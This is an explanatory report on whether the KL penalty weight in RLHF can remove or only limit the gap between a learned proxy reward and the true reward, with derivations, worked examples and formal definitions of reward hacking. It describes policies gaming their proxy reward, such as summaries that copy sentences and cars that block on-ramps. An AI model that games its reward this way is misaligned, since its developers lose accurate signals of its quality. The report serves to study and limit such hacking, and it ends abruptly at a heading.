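# Can any KL weight remove the proxy gap in RLHF, or only limit it?

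## How RLHF combines a learned reward with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write a formula for one. People compare answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to score well with the second. Because the learned score only approximates what people want, most versions of RLHF also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a weight that engineers set, usually written β. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point as it trains to raise its score.

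### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked out the procedure for pretrained language models at OpenAI. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning such a model is a *policy*: for each prompt x it gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. An unchanged copy of the starting model stays on as the *reference policy* π_ref. (Later pipelines often put a model fine-tuned on human demonstrations in this role.)

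Labellers read a prompt with four responses sampled from the model and picked the best one. A *reward model*, which is a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number r(x, y), then learned to predict the picks. Fitting it means raising

$$\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

averaged over the labelled prompts, where y_b is the response that the labeller picked. Many later systems compare two responses, which leaves two terms in the sum. Only differences in score matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses.

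In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. So training maximises the reward model's score, which is a *proxy reward*. The computation never uses the *true reward*, which is the quality the designers want. A response's *proxy error* is its proxy reward minus its true reward.

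A learned reward always has some error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) attribute this to insufficient data and human biases, among other factors. The 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues show both. On four-way comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random picks would agree 25% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. More labels can average out some of that disagreement, but not a bias the labellers share. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and a policy trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on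 news articles. Ziegler and colleagues interpreted this as a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers evaluated. A reward model could therefore predict the labellers' choices perfectly and still miss the true reward.

The reward model's score is least reliable on kinds of response that were rare in its training data. Those data come from the reference policy, at least at first. If the reference policy produces some kind of response once in ten million samples, 60,000 comparisons will almost surely contain no example of it, so the data will not constrain its score. Training then moves the policy towards responses with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. One remedy is to keep collecting labels on the current policy's responses as it trains. Ziegler and colleagues found that this helped with summaries but made little difference on simpler style tasks.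 The KL penalty is a cheaper remedy because it needs no new labels. It discourages the policy from producing kinds of response that are missing from the reward model's training data.

### KL divergence in nats

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy, for one prompt, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

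The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over responses drawn from the *trained* policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training changes these to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then 0.3 log(0.5) + 0.3 log(1) + 0.4 log(4) ≈ −0.208 + 0 + 0.555 = 0.347 nats. B contributes nothing because its probability did not change. The positive part comes entirely from C, which the reference policy seldom produced. A policy that always answered C would have a divergence of log(10) ≈ 2.30 nats, the maximum for any policy over these three responses.

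### The penalised objective and the tilted policy

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Call it the *tilted policy*. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for r, which gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute that into J. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*), an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so π\* beats every other policy. The argument needs Z to be finite, which can fail if the reward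 has no upper bound.

Now give A, B and C proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The tilted policy at several weights looks like this:

| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ (the reference) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

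As β grows, the factor e^{r/β} approaches 1 for every response, and the policy approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest score among those the reference policy supports, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) specifies. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero for every β. This excludes very few responses in practice, since a language model gives almost every string some tiny positive probability.

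Under the tilted policy, a score advantage of size β multiplies the odds of one response over another by e, so β is measured in reward per nat. Doubling both β and every score leaves the policy unchanged. Weights of 0.05 in two different systems are therefore hard to compare unless their rewards have a similar spread.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, e^{r/β} is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. They stress that without the penalty the optimum collapses onto the top-scoring response or responses, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty therefore serves a purpose unrelated to proxy error. Ziegler and colleagues had likewise given it several purposes, all of which depend on the same β. It preserves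 variety and keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent, because the labellers judged only style.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between choosing a bad target distribution and failing to reach the target. Proxy error makes the target itself wrong, which better optimisation can't fix. Real training often falls short of the target as well. In a task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum by sampling, their policies were still well below it after two million training samples, though longer training brought them most of the way there.

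### Fixed weight, target or budget

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for the style tasks they chose a target KL (6 nats for vivid description, 10 for positive sentiment) and had a controller adjust β during training. Each update multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e, where e is the relative difference between the current KL and the target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. β therefore rises when the KL is above the target and falls when it is below, by at most 2% per update.

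A hard *budget* K means maximising the proxy reward subject to KL ≤ K, with no β. At the exact optimum, varying K gives the same family of policies as varying β. The tilted policy at β = 1 in the table is also the best policy under a budget of 0.30 nats, because any policy that earned more proxy reward for the same KL or less would also have a higher J. The two methods give different results when the reward changes. If the scores of A, B and C double, a fixed β of 1 produces a policy 1.06 nats from the reference, while a budget of 0.30 nats keeps the KL at 0.30. A controller sits between the two, since it steers the KL towards a target but allows it to overshoot.

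The effect of a KL constraint also depends on which policy the divergence is measured from. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses a KL penalty with coefficient 0.1 for most applications and, separately, a KL budget measured from the *current* policy. That budget limits the intended size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies periodically resetting the reference policy to the latest trained one. Optimizing i times at weight β, with a reset after each round, has the same exact optimum as optimizing once at β/i against the original reference, so a constant β with resets is in effect a falling β. In the paper's experiments, explicitly lowering β against the original reference worked better than a constant β but not as well as the resets.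 The paper attributes this to the resets keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round.

### Per token and per response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The log-ratio for a response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats over a response of 500 tokens, so a KL figure is nearly useless unless it is labeled as per token or per response. The targets of 6 and 10 nats above were per response, on continuations of 24 tokens, or roughly 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token.

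The proxy reward typically arrives once, at the end of the response, while the program spreads the KL penalty over the tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). How the program applies the penalty can change the effect of β, so two programs with the same β can train towards different policies. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared the common implementations in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). Subtracting β times the sampled log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the training loss gives a penalty gradient that averages to zero, so β adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference, and some of their runs with this setup became unstable. The usual form of GRPO, a popular successor to PPO, puts a different estimate of the KL divergence into the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this does not optimise the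 intended objective either, although training with it was stable.

### The gold-judge experiment

Tracking the true reward through a training run would require paying people to judge thousands of responses, so researchers use a strong model, the *gold judge*, instead of human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. For each pair of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy alone, recorded the proxy and gold scores as the KL divergence grew, and found that the gold score rose at first and later fell.

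Ziegler and colleagues had done something similar on a small scale, with a sentiment classifier in place of the labellers. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated picks, they could optimise the classifier's score nearly as well as with direct access to it.

The design can measure only the gap between the proxy and gold models. The gold model always picks the response it scores higher, so its labels have none of the inconsistency of human labels. If it misses the same flaws as the people whose choices it was trained on, the experiment cannot reveal this.

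### How developers choose β now

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The adaptive controller has mostly fallen out of use. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes modern practice as using either a small constant β, such as the 0.05 in the open-source training code open-instruct, or no penalty.

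Most recipes without a KL penalty use a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a learned reward model checks the answer, for example by comparing a numerical result or running a unit test. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, drops the KL term, as is common practice, and finds that this causes neither over-optimisation nor instability. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 are also trained without it. His group also chose β = 0 for training agents that work in a computer terminal, because a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward.

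Other work keeps a small KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the term, corrects its gradient, and varies its strength by domain; for mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares KL weights of 0 and 0.005 on 7-billion-parameter models and reports steadier training with the penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on database queries, starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 at step 40, and reaches 0 at step 80. It uses the penalty to preserve exploration rather than to guard against errors in the reward, because without any penalty the variety of the policy's outputs collapsed within the first 40 steps.

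So a zero KL weight in these recipes is poor evidence that training against a learned reward can do without the penalty. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, which would explain why people training on verifiable rewards can drop it. The evidence on practice is also skewed, because closed laboratories mostly do not publish the weights they use.

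## What it would mean to remove the proxy gap

Whether some β can remove the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward depends on what "the gap" means. It could be the error in one response's score, the amount by which the proxy overestimates what training achieved, the improvement missed by training on a proxy, or the damage training did. β affects each differently, and a proof about one may not hold for the others.

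### Four quantities

As before, r(x, y) is the proxy reward of response y to prompt x. Write u(x, y) for its true reward. The proxy error is

$$\varepsilon(x,y) = r(x,y) - u(x,y).$$

This formula doesn't include the policy, so changing β doesn't change the error. Removing the error would mean making r equal to u for every response, up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the tilted policy. Limiting it would mean keeping |ε| below some constant c. Research on robust reinforcement learning has assumed such bounds, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the same formula for its "reward gap" and defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action where the proxy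 far exceeds the true reward, so under that definition the hack exists before anyone trains a policy. β can affect the error only indirectly, when people label new responses from the trained policy and a new reward model is trained on those labels.

The other three quantities do depend on the policy. Write E_π for an average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and E_ref for the same average under the reference policy. The overstatement is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward:

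$$O(\pi) = \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[u]\big).$$

Gao and colleagues plotted this quantity, using the gold judge's score in place of u, and took it as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also treats it as the degree of over-optimisation.

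The shortfall compares the policy with the best one that training on the true reward could have found within the same KL divergence:

$$S(\pi) = \max_{\pi'\,:\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\le\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[u].$$

Theoretical work often compares a policy with the best possible one, without any such limit. For RLHF that comparison would mix two causes, because even a perfect reward would leave a shortfall if the penalty kept the policy near its starting point. (Gao and colleagues use the word "shortfall" for what is called overstatement here.)

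Net harm is the true reward lost relative to the reference policy, if any:

$$H(\pi) = \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[u]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\big).$$

A policy can fall well short of the optimum and still do good, so distance from the optimum alone cannot separate beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* instead uses as its threshold the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. In RLHF the reference policy is the more natural threshold, since developers could release it instead of the trained policy. However, a trained policy could improve on a bad reference policy and still be worse than no agent. Falling below the threshold is also not necessarily a catastrophe, as in the paper's example of a robot that knocks over a vase.

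Overstatement, shortfall and net harm are each "removed" if they are zero and "limited" if they stay within some bound, which usually depends on the KL weight β or the KL budget K. All three are zero for the reference policy. An infinite β therefore removes them, but only by preventing training from changing the policy, so a claim of removal is interesting only if the policy has changed.

### A Gaussian example

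The numbers in this example were calculated for this report, not taken from a published result. Suppose that for one prompt, the true reward u of the reference policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is r = u + z, where z is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25, so the proxy has variance 1.25.

Multiplying a normal density by e^{r/β} shifts its mean but does not change its spread. Under the tilted policy, the average true reward rises by 1/β and the average noise by 0.25/β, and the KL divergence is 1.25/(2β²). Setting the divergence to K = 2 nats gives β ≈ 0.56. The true reward then rises by 1.79 and the noise by 0.45, so the proxy reward rises by 2.24.

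How much could a perfect reward have gained with the same 2 nats? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have a short argument that answers this. For any t > 0, a standard inequality gives

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{tu}\big].$$

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the last term is t²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + t/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K), or 2.00 for K = 2. Tilting by the true reward with β = 0.5 reaches this bound.

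The overstatement is 2.24 − 1.79 = 0.45, the shortfall is 2.00 − 1.79 = 0.21, and there is no net harm. Because u and z are independent, the KL divergence splits in the same way, with 1.6 of the 2 nats going into raising the true reward and 0.4 into raising the noise. With a perfect reward, all 2 nats would have gone into raising the true reward.

### Why rescaling the proxy removes the overstatement

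Dividing the proxy by 1.25 keeps every response's rank the same. The set of policies that training can reach over all values of β also stays the same, because dividing β by 1.25 as well gives the same policy as before. At 2 nats, the true gain is still 1.79, but the proxy gain falls from 2.24 to 2.24/1.25 = 1.79, so the overstatement is zero. It is zero at every other β too, since the average rescaled proxy and the average true reward both rise by 0.8/β.

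The original proxy overstates the true reward of high-scoring responses on average, because high scores are partly due to favorable noise. Gao and colleagues show that, when the true reward u and the noise z both average zero, the expected true reward of responses with a given proxy score is that score multiplied by Var(u)/(Var(u) + Var(z)). Here the factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so dividing a score by 1.25 gives the expected true reward, which is 1.79 for a response that scores 2.24.

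A proxy with this property is *calibrated*, meaning that among the reference policy's responses to a given prompt, those with score s have an average true reward of s. Calibration removes overstatement for any distribution, not just the normal one. The tilted policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on the prompt and the score, so it changes how often each score occurs but not the relative probabilities of responses that share a score. The average true reward at score s therefore remains s, and averaging over all scores gives E_π[u] = E_π[r]. Calibration also removes net harm, because tilting by a score never lowers its average.

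But the individual errors are almost as large as before. The rescaled proxy's error has variance 0.20, against 0.25 for the original. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures a policy's misalignment by its average absolute error, which for the rescaled proxy is 0.36 at every β, including at the reference policy. The shortfall also stays at 0.21. Rescaling can't separate a good response with bad luck from a worse one with good luck, because both still get the same score.

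Calibration doesn't change the shortfall here because it divides every score by the same number. Other proxies need a correction that changes the spacing or order of the scores, so training finds a different policy and the shortfall can shrink. For example, if the highest scores belonged mostly to bad responses, calibration would move those responses down the ranking. Any such improvement comes from knowing how good the responses at each score are, and β doesn't contain that information. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related check for systems that sample many responses and keep the one that scores best. The check compares true utility with the *rank* of the proxy score, so rescaling the score doesn't change the result, but it needs labelled outcomes.

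Those labels are hard to get where training needs them. In the Gaussian example, the policy at 2 nats has an average proxy score two standard deviations above the reference mean, and about 2.3% of the reference policy's responses score at least that high. At 10 nats, the average would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the reference mean, and roughly four in a million reference responses score at least that high.

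Gao and colleagues recalibrated each proxy by rescaling it so that its predicted preferences best matched the gold judge's on held-out comparisons, but a gap between proxy and gold scores still opened up as they optimised. A single multiplier can correct for Gaussian noise, but not for errors that get worse at high scores. They point out that with independent Gaussian noise alone, the gold score would always rise with the proxy. Since the gold score eventually fell, they attribute most of the decline to the proxy failing on responses unlike its training data.

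The proof has two further conditions. First, the reward model must be calibrated for each prompt, and it may need a different correction on each one. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 reference responses to each of 10 prompts, and compared each score with the response's rank. The two disagreed on most prompts, by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt. (*InfAlign* calls a score "calibrated" when it matches the rank. This differs from the calibration the proof needs, because a score can match its rank perfectly and still overstate the true reward.) Second, the trained policy must be the tilted policy itself. A training run that stops short of it may favour some responses over others with the same score, and the average true reward of the favoured responses may differ from that score even if the reward model is calibrated.

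### Hacking as a disagreement between two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It concerns a pair of reward functions and a set of policies. The pair is *hackable* on that set if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u].$$

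A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and optimisation that improves the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. But even the first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, while cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

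Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them rates every policy the same or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward.) For a language model that answers one prompt, the proof is short. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π has the same proxy reward as the mixture with some λ = a, and the same true reward as the mixture with some λ = b. If a and b differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair would be hackable. Therefore a = b for every policy,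 and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem also holds for smaller sets of policies, as long as they contain some policy together with all slight variations on it. This matters for KL penalties because, when the number of possible responses is finite and the reference policy gives each of them some probability, the policies within any positive KL budget include all slight variations on the reference. So no positive budget makes a hackable proxy unhackable.

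Restricting training to the tilted policies can rule out reversals between the proxy reward and the true reward, because these policies form a single curve as β varies. In the Gaussian example, both rewards rise along the whole curve as β falls, so they rank any two policies on it in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also show that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

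They call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". It counts a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even though training on the proxy would be unlikely to find it. They suggest a looser version that ignores reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some tolerance. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to actual hacking.

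### Hacking as a loss relative to the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues object that Skalse's condition for a good proxy is too demanding to be useful. They instead define hacking relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Under their definition, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

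In one of their environments, autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed means shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy optimised for speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Because the definition requires only a correlation on ordinary behaviour, it allows very large errors on rare behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three responses that have reference probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A spurious feature gives the rare response the highest proxy reward, but the proxy still correlates with true quality because that response hardly affects the correlation. If the true rewards were 1, 0 and −1 and the proxy rewards were 1, 0 and 2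 (illustrative values, not the paper's), the correlation under the reference policy would be 0.69.

The table applies both definitions to this rare hack at two KL weights and to four versions of the Gaussian example at 2 nats. All figures are again this report's own calculations.

| Case | Overstatement | Shortfall | Net harm | Hackable (Skalse and colleagues)? | Hacking (Laidlaw and colleagues)? |
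|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, noise variance 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0 | Yes | No |
| The same proxy divided by 1.25 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Gaussian, noise variance 99 | 19.80 | 1.80 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Proxy equal to minus the true reward | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | Yes | No, because it is not a proxy |
| Rare hack, β = 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Rare hack, β = 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |

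### A reversed proxy and a mediocre policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a good definition of reward hacking should handle two difficult cases. One is a "proxy" that is the negative of the true reward. Optimising it lowers the true reward, but they would not call that hacking, because it was never a reasonable proxy. Their definition excludes this case by requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the pair is hackable, which is correct but not very informative, since a slightly noisy proxy is hackable too.

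Laidlaw's definition of hacking excludes the reversed proxy −u, but training on that proxy still does damage. Tilting towards −u lowers the average of u at every finite β, so a larger β reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. A report that training produced no hacking in Laidlaw's sense is therefore reassuring only if somebody has checked the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which requires some measurement of the true reward.

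The other case is a policy that ends up mediocre but no worse than the reference, such as the one produced by the proxy with noise variance 99. That proxy has a correlation of 0.1 with the true reward. At 2 nats, the proxy reward rises by 20, while the true reward rises by 0.2 out of a possible 2. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately don't count this as hacking, because they want a threshold that mediocre outputs can pass. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable before any training and remains so even if the policy turns out well. Neither definition measures how far the true gain falls short of the possible gain, which is the main problem with this policy.

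*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable, but this claim depends on how hacking is defined. The paper adopts Laidlaw's definition, which it describes as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The proof shows that the best policy for the repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. That rules out net harm, but a policy that barely improved on the reference would also meet that standard.

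### Preventing hacking without removing the gap

It can be true both that a KL penalty can prevent reward hacking and that it cannot remove the proxy gap, because the first claim usually concerns net harm and the second proxy error or hackability. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that keeping a policy close to the reference can prevent hacking, although their theorem uses chi-squared divergence and they note that the KL penalty "lacks theoretical guarantees". Skalse and colleagues find that almost every proxy is hackable, and they also recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

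Both claims are true in the rare-hack example. At β = 0.25, the policy gives the bad response 69% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 0.47 to −0.38. At β = 1, it gives that response 7.5% of the time, up from 2% under the reference, and its average true reward rises to 0.60. So the larger weight prevents hacking in Laidlaw's sense. But the bad response still has the highest proxy reward, 3 points above its true reward, and a developer who lowers β again to get a higher proxy reward will bring the hack back. Correcting the proxy reward for that one response would prevent the hack at either weight.

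## How the gap and the true gain change with the KL weight

To see what happens at every KL weight, write λ = 1/β and follow the tilted policy as λ rises from zero, where it equals the reference policy. Whether a finite β can remove the gap then depends on three premises:

1. Training reaches the tilted policy, π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^{λr(x,y)}.
2. The proxy reward and the true reward stay the same whatever β is.
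3. Both rewards distinguish between some responses, but no positive rescaling of the proxy gives the true reward, even up to an added constant.

If all three hold, every finite β leaves a shortfall. A finite β can remove the overstatement only if the proxy is calibrated up to a constant, or if its errors happen to cancel at that weight. Net harm is easier to remove, and a wide range of weights may do it.

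### How an average changes as β falls

Take a single prompt and write E_λ for an average under the tilted policy. The log-probability of a response is log π_ref(y) + λr(y) − log Z(λ). The derivative of log Z is the average proxy reward, as *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows in a short proof, so

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log \pi_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r].$$

A response gains probability while its score is above the policy's current average and loses probability once it is below. For any quantity f that depends on the response, multiplying by f and averaging gives

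$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f, r).$$

So the rate of change of the average of any f equals the covariance of f with the proxy reward under the current policy. With f = r, this is the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward never falls as β falls. With f = u, it is the slope of the average true reward, which can have either sign. With f = ε, it is the slope of the average overstatement. Since r = u + ε, the slopes for u and ε add up to the slope for r.

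The KL divergence has slope λVar_λ(r). This is zero at λ = 0, so the divergence starts out quadratic while the averages start out linear:

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[u] \approx \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(u,r), \qquad O \approx \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\varepsilon,r), \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r).$$

The KL formula is exact at every λ in the Gaussian example, so the example serves as a check. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) derives the same half-variance at λ = 1.

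Eliminating λ gives a proxy gain of roughly the proxy's standard deviation times √(2·KL). Korbak and colleagues listed a similar pattern, in which reward is roughly linear in √KL throughout RLHF training, among the regularities that their Bayesian account did not explain. The expansion explains this pattern close to the reference policy, but the line would stay straight over a whole run only if the proxy's variance also stayed about the same as the policy moved.

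### A proxy with one overrated response

Suppose a prompt has three responses. A is useless, with a reference probability of 0.79 and true and proxy rewards of 0. B is good, with a probability of 0.20 and true and proxy rewards of 1. C is a hack, with a probability of 0.01, a true reward of −2 and a proxy reward of 3. The proxy exactly matches the true reward on A and B, which make up 99% of the reference policy's output, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.44. All values in the table come from applying the tilted-policy formula to these illustrative numbers.

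| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Overstatement | Rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (the reference) | 0 | 0.230 | 0.180 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.255 | 0.189 | 0.016 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.0056 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.037 | 1.7% |
| 2.29 | 0.034 | 0.370 | 0.207 | 0.113 | 3.3% |
| 1.35 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 13.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 2.15 | −1.05 | 3.15 | 64.0% |

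As the KL weight β decreases, the true reward peaks at β ≈ 2.29, returns to its starting value by β ≈ 1.35, and then falls quickly. Only weights below about 1.35 therefore cause net harm.

### Near the reference, gain and overstatement shrink together

Dividing the two linear approximations cancels λ:

$$\frac{\text{overstatement}}{\text{true gain}} \;\to\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\varepsilon,r)}{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(u,r)} \quad\text{as } \beta\to\infty.$$

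The right-hand side depends on the reference policy and the two rewards, but not on β. Once β is large, doubling it halves both the overstatement and the true gain. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty keeps the proxy accurate but also limits how much the policy can learn.

In the three-response example the covariances are 0.1385 and 0.0986, so the limiting ratio is 1.40. Even with the most cautious weight, each unit of true gain comes with about 1.4 units of overstatement. The limit is also the best case here. The ratio is 1.43 at β = 100, where the true gain is only 0.001, then 1.7 at β = 10 and 4.2 at the peak. (In the Gaussian example it is 0.25 at every β.)

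For a small KL budget K, a larger β also shrinks the shortfall, but the shortfall stays the same fraction of the possible gain. A perfect reward could raise the average true reward by about √(2K) times its standard deviation. The proxy achieves a fraction of this gain equal to its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy, which is 0.44 here.

One could instead compare the trained policy with the policy that the same β would have produced from the true reward. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that, for small λ, the KL divergence between the two is about λ²Var_ref(ε)/2. The divergence between the true-reward policy and the reference is about λ²Var_ref(u)/2. The ratio of these divergences is Var_ref(ε)/Var_ref(u), so β cancels again. In the example the ratio is 1.19, so the true-reward policy is further from the trained policy than from the reference.

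### When a small departure helps

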